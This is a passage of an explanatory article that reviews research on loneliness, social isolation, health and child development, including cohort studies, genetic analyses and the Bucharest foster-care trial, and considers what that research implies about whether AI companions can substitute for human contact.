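# Is human contact irreplaceable for wellbeing? What research on social connection implies for AI companions

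## What would it mean for human contact to be irreplaceable?

An AI companion is a conversational AI system designed or used for friendship, romance or emotional support. Millions of people now talk to one, which gives practical importance to an older question in psychology about which of the benefits people get from each other depend on the other party being a person. People with few or poor relationships tend to be less happy and die earlier, and infants without steady care develop badly. It is much less clear whether software could supply what they lack.

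One respondent in Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey of American users, described the AI at bedtime: "exhausted from the day's toil, it is a comforting companion." If this person talks to it every evening for a year, does it do for them what a friend would?

Comfort from an AI companion counts for something, but it doesn't show that the AI can replace a friend, because things that clearly can't, such as a hot bath, are comforting too. Better evidence would be that after a year the person is less lonely than they would have been without the AI, still calls their sister, and has someone to drive them to hospital. The case against would be that the comfort is gone by morning, that the person's other relationships weaken in the meantime, or that spending the same hour with a person would have helped far more. Even if the results were good on all of these, some people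 would say something is missing, because nobody at the other end is glad to hear from the user.

A substitute meets a need in place of human contact, while a supplement adds to human contact without replacing it. Displacement is a fall in human contact that happens because time, attention or motivation goes to something else, whether or not that other thing meets the need. Wellbeing is how well a person's life goes for them, which researchers usually measure by asking about mood, life satisfaction and sense of meaning.

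Loneliness also differs from social isolation. Loneliness is the distressing feeling that one's relationships fall short of what one wants, while social isolation is an objective lack of social ties or contact, whether or not it hurts. A retired farmer who lives alone, speaks to his brother on Sundays and wants no more company is isolated but not lonely. A student can be lonely despite eating with her four flatmates every night, because she believes that none of them knows her. The World Health Organization's *Social connection linked to improved health and reduced risk of early death* (2025) reports that loneliness affects 1 in 6 people worldwide and is most common among the young, while isolation affects up to 1 in 3 older adults and 1 in 4 adolescents, though the data on isolation are more limited. An AI companion might make the farmer's evenings livelier or the student's less painful,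 but it would not give either of them another human tie.

### The need to belong

Much of the argument about substitutes goes back to Baumeister and Leary (1995). *The Need to Belong* proposed that people have a basic drive for frequent, pleasant interactions, mostly free of conflict, within lasting bonds of mutual care. Pleasant contact with a series of strangers would not satisfy this drive, and neither would a devoted brother who never calls. Baumeister and Leary called it a need rather than a want because going without such contact does damage beyond passing distress. They also said that their theory would be refuted if many people were found to live happy, healthy lives in isolation.

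The wording of the second condition makes a large difference for software. Baumeister and Leary wrote that the person must *believe* that the other cares. They noted that a record of behaviour alone might not distinguish a conversation with a friend from the same conversation with a stranger. The belief that the other cares is close to what psychologists call perceived responsiveness, a person's sense that a partner understands, values and cares about them. In the survey by Elon University, 43% of AI users agreed that AI understands them as a person and 36% that it cares about their wellbeing. If the belief itself produces the benefit, it may do so even when it is false.

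Reciprocity is harder to fake. It means that both partners give and receive, and that each has needs and can be affected by the other. Baumeister and Leary thought it plausible that reciprocity is "merely desirable rather than essential", although the evidence they collected leaned the other way. Hays had expected people to be most satisfied with relationships that brought high rewards at low cost. He found that rewards plus costs predicted satisfaction much better, so people seemed to like giving as well as getting. In studies of unrequited love, people who received love without returning it found the experience unpleasant, as did those whose love was not returned. Baumeister and Leary judged this evidence consistent but scattered and mostly indirect. A respondent to Elon University was firmer, writing that "Giving to others is a very important element in real relationships." Parasocial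 relationships, which are lasting one-sided bonds with celebrities, online creators or fictional characters, also lack reciprocity, which is why research on fans is relevant to chatbots.

Baumeister and Leary's 1995 theory also leaves room for replacements. They claimed that the need to belong can attach to any other *human being*, and that a new relationship can substitute for a lost one. Remarriage, for example, tends to reduce or remove the higher risks of illness and death that divorced people face. Women in prison form make-believe families, with some inmates playing parents, spouses and children to others. But the same women go to great lengths to keep the bond with their real children outside, and good friendships do not cancel the harm of a bad marriage. Substitution seems to work best between relationships of the same kind, such as one marriage for another. Every replacement Baumeister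 and Leary discussed was human, so extending their claim to software is a new hypothesis.

The other claim is that the need can be satiated. Once people have enough close ties, they look for fewer new ones, and each extra one adds less. The average student has the great majority of their meaningful interactions with the same six people, and people who fall in love see less of their old friends (though a shortage of hours would explain that equally well). If an AI companion satisfies the need, wanting less company afterwards is harmless. But if it only reduces the desire for company, the person stops looking for people while the need remains unmet.

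Baumeister and Leary suspected that people who have only a lasting bond or only frequent contact get part of the benefit. Most of their evidence came from people who had a bond but lacked contact. They found no rigorous studies of people who had plenty of contact but no lasting bond. That group includes users who chat every night with an AI that they don't believe cares about them.

### Three claims under one word

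People who call human contact irreplaceable can mean quite different things, and evidence that sinks one version may leave another untouched.

The strongest version of the claim is that no substitute for human contact gives any benefit. This is easy to test, because a single sound demonstration that a chatbot, robot or pet left people better off than they would otherwise have been would refute it. Some trials report that talking to an AI companion eases loneliness in the short run, so few researchers would defend this version without qualification.

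A more moderate version holds that substitutes provide some of the benefits of human contact but not all of them. Software might help someone through a bad evening but do nothing for their health ten years later. Refuting this claim would require showing that a substitute matches good human contact on every important outcome over a long period. Nobody can do that without long studies, so their absence gives the claim's defenders a partly unearned advantage. They should explain which benefits substitutes lack and why.

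The last version is that a substitute could provide every measurable benefit and still lack something valuable. A widow might get warm letters from an old friend for years and never learn that the friend died early on and a hired writer took over. Her mood, health and loneliness scores might be the same as if the friend had kept writing. Many people would still say that she lost something. No trial could settle whether they are right, because the claim is about cases where all the measurements are equal.

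### Compared with what, for how long, and on which outcome

Whether the evening user's AI "works" depends first on the comparison condition, which is what the control group in a study does, such as talking to a person, keeping a diary or doing nothing. For the same person, the same AI may look very good compared with doing nothing but poor compared with a phone call from a friend. The comparison with doing nothing tests whether the AI gives any benefit, and only the comparison with a person tests whether it could take a person's place. The Elon University survey, in which 77% of users said they often or sometimes feel better after talking to AI, made neither comparison.

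Time span and outcome matter just as much, as a Gallup survey of young people illustrates. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reported that those who scroll through online content when lonely and those who spend time with someone in person rated the two remedies almost equally helpful. Yet young people with strong in-person friendships felt lonely less often, and there was no comparable difference between those with strong and weak online-only friendships. The survey cannot prove that the friendships caused the lower loneliness, but relief in the moment is weak grounds for assuming that an activity will prevent later loneliness.

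### AI companions in 2026 and who uses them

Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* lists Replika, Character.AI, Candy.AI and Nomi among the apps that companies build expressly for relationships. On Character.AI, users pick or create a persona, such as a fictional hero, mentor, therapist or romantic partner, and the software answers in character. Companion systems can also carry memories from one session to the next, so the relationship appears to have a history. Sara Megan Kay, who discovered Replika in 2021 and calls her AI, Jack, her husband, told Axios that users like her are lonely but not stupid.

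Most AI companionship probably happens on general-purpose chatbots rather than dedicated companion apps. Among people Elon University classed as AI companion users, 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months and only 8% had used Character.AI.

Estimates of how many people use AI for companionship range from a few percent to three-quarters, mainly because researchers count different things. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, asked 5,119 US adults in February 2026 whether they ever use chatbots "for companionship". Four percent said they did, and 10% said they used them for emotional support or advice. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* reports that 7% of adults under 30 use chatbots for companionship and 20% for emotional support, compared with 1% and 2% of those aged 65 and over. Elon University's May survey found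 a much higher figure, 27% of adult internet users, but it counted anyone who had used AI for at least one of seven purposes, including amusing themselves. Only a fifth of that group had turned to AI when feeling lonely, which is about 5% of adult internet users and close to Pew's 4%.

Estimates vary even more for teenagers. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) found that in autumn 2025, 64% of Americans aged 13 to 17 used chatbots, 16% had used them for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. A 2025 survey cited in *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that roughly three-quarters of US teenagers had used an AI companion. A gap that large is unlikely to be a real change in behaviour, and the second survey probably defined "companion" more loosely. The newest American figures don't resolve the difference. *Almost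 half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (Youth AI Safety Institute, 2026) reports that 77% of teenagers have used AI in their free time and 47% do so at least weekly, but free-time use includes much more than companionship.

Gallup asked more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries specifically about using AI for companionship, and a third had done so. These users were lonelier than their peers, but the researchers could not tell whether loneliness led them to use AI, resulted from that use or had some other cause. Gault also reported that 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. So even if every young person without such a friendship used an AI companion, nearly four in five companion users would still have one.

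### How to read the statistics

A relative risk compares how often something happens in two groups. According to WHO, lonely people are twice as likely to become depressed, a relative risk of 2. Teenagers who felt lonely were 22% more likely to get lower grades, a relative risk of 1.22. Neither number measures how common the outcome is. If 5 in 100 people who are not lonely became depressed over some period, a doubled risk would mean that 10 in 100 lonely people did. If the starting rate were 1 in 1,000, it would mean 2 in 1,000.

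Odds ratios can be mistaken for relative risks. Zhang and colleagues followed users of Character.AI for about a year and reported an odds ratio of 1.95 for continued use among those who had used it more intensively at the start. Of the 439 people who answered the second survey, 331 were still using the app, so the odds of continuing were about three to one. Multiplying by 1.95 gives odds of about six to one, which raises the chance of continuing from 75% to 86% rather than nearly doubling it. Odds ratios and relative risks are nearly equal when an outcome is rare. Studies of death rates often use a third measure, the hazard ratio, which compares the rate of deaths at any given moment and can usually be read as a relative risk.

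A standardised effect is a difference or association expressed in standard deviations, which lets readers compare studies that used different scales. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread, and on a bell-shaped curve about two-thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average. If a trial lowers loneliness by 0.2 standard deviations, the average person in the treated group is less lonely than about 58% of the comparison group. That share would be 50% with no effect and 69% with an effect of 0.5. As an example of an association, Zhang and colleagues found that users whose chatbot use was one standard deviation more intense spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with people in person. If the standard deviation of in-person time were ten hours a week, that would be 1.7 fewer hours a week.

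Loneliness scores come from questionnaires. The best-known, the UCLA Loneliness Scale, has 20 items, each scored from 1 to 4, so totals run from 20 to 80, and higher totals mean more loneliness. A three-item version asks how often people lack companionship, feel left out and feel isolated, and its totals run from 3 to 9. A one-point drop on this version means that one answer moved one step, for instance from "often" to "some of the time". There is no agreed score at which loneliness begins. A person who talks to an AI every night may have the AI in mind when she answers the question about companionship, so her score may improve even if the number of people in her life stays the same.

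## Does a lack of human contact cause poor health?

Lonely and isolated people tend to die earlier than others of the same age, but it is harder to show that the lack of contact shortens their lives. Whether it does affects how much an AI companion could improve health, because relieving loneliness can prevent heart disease only if loneliness helps cause it.

Most of the evidence comes from cohort studies, in which researchers question a large group of people and then record who dies over the following years. In 2023 one team pooled 90 such studies covering 2.2 million adults. Isolated people had about a 32% higher risk of death than people who weren't isolated, and lonely people had about a 14% higher risk than people who weren't lonely. *Social isolation as a risk factor for all-cause mortality* (Naito, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports almost the same increase for isolation, 33%, from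 27 studies. The increase barely changed with the questionnaire researchers used to measure isolation, and isolated people died earlier in rich, middle-income and poor countries.

*Loneliness, social isolation, and living alone* (Nakou, Dragioti and colleagues, 2025) combined 86 studies of older adults. The hazard ratios for death were 1.35 for isolation, 1.21 for living alone and 1.14 for loneliness. If 10 in 100 older people with ordinary social lives died over some period, about 13 in 100 isolated people and 11 in 100 lonely people would die. The three syntheses draw on many of the same cohorts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

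The results behind these averages also vary widely. Nakou and colleagues estimated that a new study of loneliness would probably produce a hazard ratio between 0.89 and 1.46, and a new study of isolation one between 0.94 and 1.94. Both ranges include 1, the value at which death rates don't differ, so the link may be absent in some populations. The researchers also found signs of publication bias, the tendency for studies with striking results to be published more often. Higher-quality studies of isolation gave a hazard ratio of 1.31, compared with 1.81 for lower-quality ones. The true averages are therefore probably somewhat lower than the reported ones.

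### From a relative risk to a number of deaths

WHO links about 871,000 deaths a year to loneliness, or roughly 100 every hour. A small relative risk can produce such a large number because loneliness is common. The standard tool for this kind of estimate is the attributable fraction, the share of deaths in a period that would not have happened then if nobody had been lonely:

p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1))

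Here p is the proportion of people who are lonely and RR is the relative risk. With p = 1/6 and RR = 1.14, the fraction is 0.0233 / 1.0233, or about 2.3%.

To do the same calculation with whole people, suppose that 1,000 of 6,000 people are lonely, and that 100 in every 1,000 people who are not lonely die over some period. Then 500 of the 5,000 people who are not lonely die. Among the 1,000 lonely people, 114 die, instead of the 100 who would have died without the extra risk. So 14 of the 614 deaths, or 2.3%, are extra.

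Roughly 60 million people die each year, and 2.3% of that is about 1.4 million. This is only an illustration, and WHO's lower figure must come from different inputs. The simple calculation is weak partly because it assumes loneliness is equally common at every age, whereas young people are the loneliest and old people account for most deaths. The result also depends a good deal on p. WHO's *From loneliness to social connection* (2025) puts loneliness at about 11% in richer countries and 24% in low-income ones, which would give fractions of 1.5% and 3.3%.

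A bigger problem is that the formula counts all of the extra risk as an effect of loneliness. People who carry a cigarette lighter have a high relative risk of lung cancer because many of them smoke, but the same formula would attribute thousands of deaths to lighters. Loneliness caused the 871,000 deaths only if its association with mortality is causal.

### Why lonely people might die earlier anyway

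Confounding occurs when a third factor causes both the loneliness and the illness. Poverty could do this, since it makes it harder to go out with friends and also damages health in many other ways. Reverse causation occurs when the illness causes the loneliness. For example, a woman with failing lungs stops going to choir practice, becomes lonely, and dies of the lung disease she already had.

Researchers try to deal with both by adjusting their figures to compare lonely people with others of similar income, habits and health. In the synthesis by Nakou and colleagues, studies that adjusted for cognitive function gave a hazard ratio for loneliness of 1.08, against 1.16 in the other studies. The lower figure may be more accurate, because dementia can make people withdraw from company years before it kills them. But if loneliness itself speeds up cognitive decline, adjusting for cognition removes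 part of a real effect. With a relative risk of 1.08, the attributable fraction in the example above would fall from 2.3% to 1.3%.

The timing of deaths gives another clue. Akinyemi, Eze and colleagues (2026), in *Loneliness and all-cause mortality in the United States*, identified 28,944 patients whose medical records contained a code for loneliness or a related problem. They matched each one with a patient of similar age, sex, ethnicity and medical history. The hazard ratio for death was 1.52 over the first year, 1.35 over three years and 1.29 over five. More than half of the five-year gap in survival had opened by the end of the first year.

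Akinyemi and colleagues attribute the falling ratio to survivor selection, in which the frailest lonely patients die first and leave a hardier group. Reverse causation would produce the same pattern, because doctors are more likely to record that a patient lives alone when the patient's health is already declining. The team excluded patients in palliative care, but matching on diagnoses doesn't account for how sick each patient is. Their codes for "loneliness" also included living alone and burn-out, so it isn't clear how many of these patients felt lonely.

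Reverse causation probably doesn't explain the whole link between loneliness and illness, though. In *Observational and genetic evidence disagree*, Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) followed 476,100 people in UK Biobank, a British health study, for about 12 years. Lonely people developed 30 of 56 diseases more often than others did. The results were much the same when the researchers excluded illnesses that began in the first two years. Confounding could still explain the link, as could slow illnesses that begin long before they are diagnosed.

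### Comparing siblings and comparing genes

It would be unethical to assign people to years of loneliness in a trial, so researchers have looked for comparisons in which some of the usual confounders cancel out.

One option is to compare lonely people with their less lonely siblings, who had the same parents, grew up with much the same income and share about half of the genes that vary between people. If the lonelier siblings have worse health, a poor childhood home can't be the reason. In practice, researchers calculate the average loneliness in each set of siblings and measure how far each sibling is above or below it. The link between that deviation and health is called the within-family effect. The method doesn't account for differences that arise between siblings, so it can't rule out reverse causation. For example, a car accident might disable one brother, and his disability might then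 make him lonely.

Mendelian randomisation uses genes to test whether loneliness causes disease. Researchers scan the genomes of a very large number of people for variants that are slightly more common among lonely people. Chance determines which of their parents' variants people inherit, and later events such as illness or job loss can't change them. The researchers then check whether people who carry more of these variants also have more of a disease, and divide the variants' association with the disease by their association with loneliness. If a set of variants raised the chance of being lonely by 2 percentage points and the chance of depression by 0.4 points, the estimate would be 0.4 / 2 = 0.2, meaning that loneliness raises the chance of depression by 20 percentage points.

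The division is valid only if the variants influence loneliness, share no common cause with the disease, and affect the disease through loneliness alone. The last condition is hard to meet because no gene directly determines whether a person has anyone to talk to. A variant might affect loneliness by making people anxious or prone to low mood, which could harm their health even if they had plenty of friends. Geneticists call this horizontal pleiotropy. The variants also have only weak effects on loneliness, so the estimates have wide margins of error.

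Sibling comparisons and genetic analyses have different weaknesses, so a result that appears in both is more convincing than a result from either alone.

### What the stronger methods found

Hilliard, Wootton and colleagues (2026) applied both methods to UK Biobank data in *Investigating relationships between loneliness, social isolation and health*. They also made ordinary comparisons that adjusted for income, education and other factors. The table shows some of their results.

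| Exposure and outcome | Ordinary comparison | Sibling comparison | Genetic analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness and depression | Link | Link | Link |
| Loneliness and having two or more health conditions | Link | Link | Link |
| Loneliness and death | Link | Link | Too imprecise to tell |
| Loneliness and heart failure | Link | Link | No clear link |
| Loneliness and coronary artery disease | Link | No clear link | No clear link |
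| Isolation and lower happiness | Link | Link | Link |
| Isolation and death | Link | Link | Too imprecise to tell |

The evidence is strongest for mental health and wellbeing. Hilliard and colleagues found evidence with every method that loneliness raises the risk of self-harm and depression and lowers happiness and the sense of meaning in life. Every method also gave evidence of an effect on general health, measured by the number of health conditions and by quality-adjusted life years, which combine length of life with health. Isolation had consistent effects on happiness and meaning but not on depression.

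The researchers found no consistent effect of loneliness or isolation on coronary artery disease, heart failure, stroke, type 2 diabetes or blood pressure. Lonely people had more strokes and diabetes before the researchers accounted for disability or adversity in childhood, but the differences were no longer clear afterward. Heart failure came closest to an exception, because the link held when they compared siblings.

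Loneliness may still harm the heart. The margins of error were wide enough to include effects that would matter, and Hilliard and colleagues say they can't rule them out. The effect on general health is also a little puzzling if no single disease explains it. The researchers suggest that several effects too small to detect may add up, that mental illness may account for it, or that loneliness may contribute to diseases they didn't test.

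Liang and colleagues had genetic data on 26 of the 30 diseases that lonely people developed more often. Their genetic analysis supported a causal effect of loneliness for only six: depression, substance abuse, asthma, an underactive thyroid, sleep apnoea and hearing loss. Hilliard and colleagues didn't test the last four, which are physical, so their results don't conflict with Liang's on those diseases. For the other 20 of the 26, including heart disease, stroke and type 2 diabetes, Liang and colleagues concluded that loneliness is probably a marker of risk and not a cause.

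For some of the 20, that conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The genetic estimate for ischaemic heart disease was an odds ratio of 1.75, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) from 1.01 to 3.03. It lost statistical significance only after a correction for testing many diseases at once. The estimate for type 2 diabetes was 1.62 (0.91 to 2.89), which is compatible with both no effect and a large one. The estimate for stroke was much more precise, at 1.02 (0.94 to 1.11).

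The two teams disagree about whether illness causes loneliness. After correcting for multiple tests, Liang and colleagues found no genetic evidence that any of the 26 diseases causes loneliness. Hilliard and colleagues found that depression and loneliness each increase the other.

Both teams relied heavily on UK Biobank, so neither has independently confirmed the other's findings. Its volunteers were 38 to 73 years old when they joined, and they are healthier and better off than the British average. The findings may not hold for teenagers and people in their twenties, who use AI companions more than older people do. Genetic estimates also reflect a lifelong tendency to loneliness, so an app that makes someone less lonely for a few months might reduce their depression much less than those estimates imply.

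### Loneliness and isolation barely overlap

In UK Biobank, the correlation between loneliness and isolation was only 0.13. A correlation of 0 means two things are unrelated, and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. Squaring 0.13 gives 0.017, so differences in isolation account for less than 2% of the differences in loneliness. Many people are isolated but not lonely, like the contented retired farmer, or lonely but not isolated, like the student with four flatmates.

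The figure is probably too low because the measures were crude. Hilliard and colleagues measured loneliness with a single yes-or-no question about whether people often felt lonely. Their isolation score combined household size with how often people saw friends and family, but left out clubs and colleagues. Even if the true correlation were several times higher, many people would have one problem without the other. An AI companion could therefore make someone less lonely but no less isolated, while a weekly visit from a volunteer could reduce isolation without relieving loneliness.

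Whether loneliness or isolation needs fixing seems to depend on the outcome. When Hilliard and colleagues put both into the same genetic analysis, the effect of isolation on happiness faded away, perhaps because isolation makes people unhappy mainly by making them lonely. Relieving loneliness might therefore provide most of the possible benefit for happiness.

For death, though, a rough calculation suggests that most of the link with isolation comes from something other than felt loneliness. Suppose isolation shortened lives only by making people lonely. If the lonely and isolated groups were about the same size, a correlation of 0.13 would make loneliness about 13 percentage points more common among isolated people. Lonely people have a death rate about 14% higher than others, so isolated people's death rate would be about 2% higher (0.13 × 14%). Even with a correlation of 0.5, it would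 be only 7% higher. In the pooled studies, it was 32% to 35% higher. The rest could come from something that other people do for us, or from confounding by illnesses that keep people at home and later kill them.

### How relationships might protect health

*Stress and depression.* According to Akinyemi and colleagues, loneliness triggers the stress response and raises cortisol and related hormones. Over time, these promote inflammation, disrupt the immune system and damage the lining of the blood vessels. *Plasma proteomic signatures of social isolation and loneliness* (2025) offers some support. It examined 2,920 proteins in the blood of 42,062 UK Biobank participants. The proteins associated with isolation and loneliness are involved in inflammation and defence against viruses, and more than half of them predicted later heart disease, diabetes, stroke or death.

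That fits the stress account, but smoking and undiagnosed illness raise inflammation too. When Liang and colleagues adjusted for markers of inflammation, the link between loneliness and each disease shrank by only 2% to 18%. Hilliard and colleagues found that lonely people had lower blood pressure in both the ordinary and sibling comparisons, though chronic stress should raise it.

Depressive symptoms accounted for far more, between 49% and 87%. This is hard to interpret because people reported their depression and their loneliness at the same time. Depression could be a step on the causal path, where loneliness makes people depressed and depression then damages their health. It could also be a confounder that came first and caused both the loneliness and the disease. The adjustment gives the same percentage either way. The genetic results suggest that loneliness causes at least some of the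 depression.

If a lack of human contact harms health mainly through stress and depression, relieving the feeling of loneliness could be enough to prevent the harm, whatever relieves it. An AI companion would be most likely to help in this case. However, the relief would have to last, because the proposed damage builds up over years. The body might also need touch or physical presence to calm down fully.

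*Health behaviour.* Naito and colleagues suggest that isolated people lose the motivation to look after themselves, and so exercise less, eat badly, smoke and drink. Liang and colleagues' figures support only part of this. Eighteen percent of lonely people smoked, compared with 10% of others. But lonely people drank alcohol less often, though they may have drunk more at a time, and they exercised only slightly less (390 minutes a week compared with 403). Health behaviours accounted for between 5% and 47% of the link between loneliness and disease, depending on the disease.

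Whether relief from loneliness would help depends on why lonely people have unhealthy habits. Someone who smokes because their evenings are miserable may smoke less if talking to an AI improves those evenings. But if they smoke because nobody at home objects, they will keep smoking even if they enjoy the conversation. An AI could object to the smoking, but that is different from making the user feel accompanied, and a companion designed to please its users might be bad at it.

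Friends and relatives give practical help, such as driving people to hospital, collecting prescriptions, cooking after an operation and lending money. The studies above offer almost no direct evidence on how many lives this saves. Nakou and colleagues deliberately excluded studies of social support, and most measures of isolation count ties and contacts without recording what anyone did. The indirect evidence is that isolation predicts death much better than loneliness does, and that the link between isolation and death remains when siblings are compared.

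Differences between men and women point in the same direction. *Loneliness without an epidemic* (Chowdhury, Corbett and colleagues, 2026), a review focused on American men, reports that men are on average about as lonely as women but face a greater risk of severe outcomes such as suicide and early death. In the synthesis by Nakou and colleagues, living alone was associated with a hazard ratio of 1.49 for men but only 1.07 for women, which is too close to 1 to count as a clear difference. Perhaps many men rely on a partner to cook, book appointments and insist that they keep them. Men who end up living alone may also have been in worse health to begin with.

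Feeling less lonely doesn't provide this kind of practical help. A man who can't drive after eye surgery still needs a lift, even if he has spent a cheerful morning talking to Replika. Software can order a taxi or a grocery delivery, which can replace some of this help, at least for people who can pay.

Human contact may also protect health because other people notice when something is wrong. A wife sees that one side of her husband's face has dropped and calls an ambulance, or a neighbour knocks because the curtains are still closed at noon. Early treatment makes a large difference in a stroke, so such moments plausibly save lives. However, none of the cohort studies recorded them, so this explanation rests on the same indirect evidence as the one about practical help.

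Relieving loneliness would not be enough here either, and it could conceivably backfire. If an AI companion makes someone content to see fewer people, fewer people will be around to notice when something is wrong. A companion could do some of this monitoring by asking about symptoms or raising the alarm when its user failed to appear. The protection would come from the monitoring, so it would work equally well for a user who found the companion dull.

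## What do infants and children need from other people?

Most researchers who study adults can only observe who is lonely and who falls ill. Studies of young children offer stronger evidence about cause and effect, because researchers in Romania randomly chose which children would leave an institution for a foster family. In older experiments on monkeys, researchers replaced the mother with an object.

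### Attachment and the cloth mother

The British psychiatrist John Bowlby, who developed attachment theory, argued that infants are born with a tendency to bond with the few people who look after them. Nelson, Zeanah and Fox (2019), in *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development*, say that these bonds usually form at 7 to 9 months and that only extreme neglect prevents them. A securely attached one-year-old uses her carer as a base. She crawls off to inspect a new toy, glances back, and hurries to the carer if a stranger alarms her. Bowlby thought such moments give children lasting expectations about whether other people will help them. Other psychologists think later relationships can change those expectations.

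Many of Bowlby's contemporaries believed that infants love their mothers because mothers feed them. In the late 1950s the American psychologist Harry Harlow tested this by taking newborn rhesus monkeys from their mothers and giving each two artificial mothers, a bare wire cylinder and one covered in sponge rubber and soft towelling. For half of the infants, the milk came from a bottle on the wire mother. These infants drank there but spent most of the day on the cloth mother. When Harlow frightened them with a noisy mechanical toy, they ran to the cloth mother, clung to it, and after a while turned to look at the toy. In an unfamiliar room they explored if the cloth mother was there and crouched or cried if it wasn't.

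So a padded object that never did anything could serve as a secure base, at least in the short run. It gave the infants something soft to hold, and once they had drunk enough, that mattered more to them than food.

But monkeys that grew up with a cloth mother and no live companions became badly disturbed adults. They rocked back and forth, clutched and bit themselves, and had trouble mating. Many of the females that did give birth ignored their infants or attacked them. Daily play with other young monkeys prevented much of this, even when the only mother was made of cloth. Nelson and colleagues add that time with younger monkeys seemed to reverse many of the effects in animals that had been separated early. Monkeys that had peers but no mother were still anxious and impulsive as adults.

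An infant's preference is therefore a poor guide to what it needs. The cloth mother scored well on hours of contact per day, a measure a company might use to judge an app, but it did not give infants everything they needed.

At least one symptom of isolation in infant monkeys comes from a lack of movement, and a machine can prevent it. William Mason and Gershon Berkson (1975) raised some infants with an artificial mother that moved around the cage and others with one that stood still. The infants with the stationary mother developed the habitual rocking typical of isolated monkeys, and those with the moving one did not.

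### The Bucharest trial

The Bucharest Early Intervention Project is the only randomised trial that has compared foster care with institutional care. *A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* reports that the researchers screened 187 children aged 6 to 31 months in six institutions and excluded 51 who had serious medical conditions, such as genetic syndromes. They assigned the other 136 at random by drawing numbers from a hat. Half of the children, at an average age of about 22 months, went to foster families that the project had recruited, trained and paid. The other half received usual care, which at first meant staying in the institution. The researchers also followed 72 children of the same age who had always lived with their own parents in Bucharest.

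Leaving half of the children in an institution needs to be justified. Nelson (2007) explained that the Romanian authorities had invited the study and that the city had only about one government foster family, so without the trial all of the children would probably have stayed in institutions. The team also promised not to stop any child from moving to a family later. By the age of four and a half, only 20 of the 68 children in the usual-care group were still in institutions, and by 18 all but 13 had moved to a family at some point.

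The researchers analyzed each child's results as part of the randomly assigned group, wherever the child later lived. This keeps the comparison fair, but for most children the trial compares early family care with late family care, so it probably underestimates the harm of growing up entirely in an institution.

Bos, Zeanah and colleagues (2011), in *Psychiatric Outcomes in Young Children with a History of Institutionalization*, report that when the trial began, 19% of the children in institutions had a secure attachment to their favourite member of staff, while 74% of the children in families had one to their mother. The researchers assessed attachment with the Strange Situation, in which observers watch how a child plays and how the child reacts when the carer leaves the room and comes back.

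The table shows some of the later results. *Foster care leads to sustained cognitive gains following severe early deprivation* (Humphreys, King and colleagues, 2022) tested IQ at 18. *Psychosocial deprivation and receptive language ability* (Humphreys, Machlin and colleagues, 2020) tested how many spoken words the participants understood at the same age. *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents* (Niu, Buzzell and colleagues, 2024) asked teenagers and their carers about the teenagers' anger and temper, and scored the answers from 0 to 12.

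| Outcome | Foster care | Usual care | Never in an institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure attachment at 3½ (Bos and colleagues) | 49% | 18% | 65% |
| IQ at 4½ (Nelson) | 81 | 73 | 109 |
| IQ at 18 (Humphreys and colleagues, 2022) | 73 | 65 | 95 |
| Word comprehension at 18 (Humphreys and colleagues, 2020) | 89 | 84 | 105 |
| Irritability at 16 (Niu and colleagues) | 2.6 | 3.8 | 1.3 |

IQ tests have a standard deviation of 15 points, so foster care raised IQ at 18 by about 0.6 standard deviations. The foster group was still 1.4 standard deviations below the young people who had never lived in an institution. This second gap is weaker evidence about care, because children were not randomly assigned to grow up in or out of institutions. For instance, the children in institutions had lower birth weights, and their mothers may have had worse nutrition or care during pregnancy. The difference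 in word comprehension between the foster and usual-care groups could be due to chance.

*A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis* pooled 7,088 test scores and ratings from nearly 20 years. Foster care had its largest effect, 0.61 standard deviations, on symptoms of reactive attachment disorder, in which a child in distress rarely seeks comfort from anyone. It reduced symptoms of disinhibited social engagement disorder, in which children treat strangers as if they knew them, by 0.35 standard deviations. In one test at age four and a half, most of the usual-care children tested walked out the door with an unfamiliar man who said he had something to show them. Almost none of the children from ordinary families did.

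The effect on symptoms of anxiety and depression was smaller, at 0.22, and there was no clear effect on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Aggression and rule-breaking differed little between the groups in early childhood, but by adolescence the foster group had fewer of these problems. Unlike the IQ results, most of the psychiatric ratings came from the child's caregiver, and foster parents may describe their children more generously than staff do.

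### Does the age at rescue matter?

Early results suggested a deadline of about age two for moving children into foster care. Nelson reported that at three and a half, children in the foster group who had moved before 18 months had an average developmental score of 94, compared with 89 for those who moved between 18 and 24 months and about 80 for those who moved later. Children who entered foster care before two were also more likely to become securely attached, according to ScienceBlog's *Early foster care boosts quality of institutionalized children's ties to caregivers*.

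The pattern was less clear a year later, when the same four age groups had average IQs of 85, 87, 78 and 72. In the pooled analysis, the advantage of an early move was clear at age 8, but by 16 it was small enough that it could have been due to chance. By then, whether the placement had lasted mattered more. Teenagers who still lived with their original foster family scored 0.37 standard deviations higher on the combined measures of IQ, growth and brain activity than those who had left it. More than half had left. Nobody randomised who stayed and who left, and a difficult child may be more likely to lose a placement, although the two groups had looked similar at the start of the trial.

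The English and Romanian Adoptees Study suggests an earlier threshold. It followed children whom British families adopted after the Romanian government fell in 1989. *Early childhood deprivation and the impact of negative life events* reports that children who had spent less than six months in an institution were largely unaffected. *Do natural experiments have an important future* describes problems with attention, emotions and social behaviour that lasted into adulthood among those who had spent longer there, but no lasting cognitive impairment. The Bucharest trial can't test a six-month threshold because its youngest child was nearly seven months old when foster care began. Perhaps the adoptees recovered better cognitively than the Bucharest children because their new homes were richer and more permanent.

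### The participants as adults

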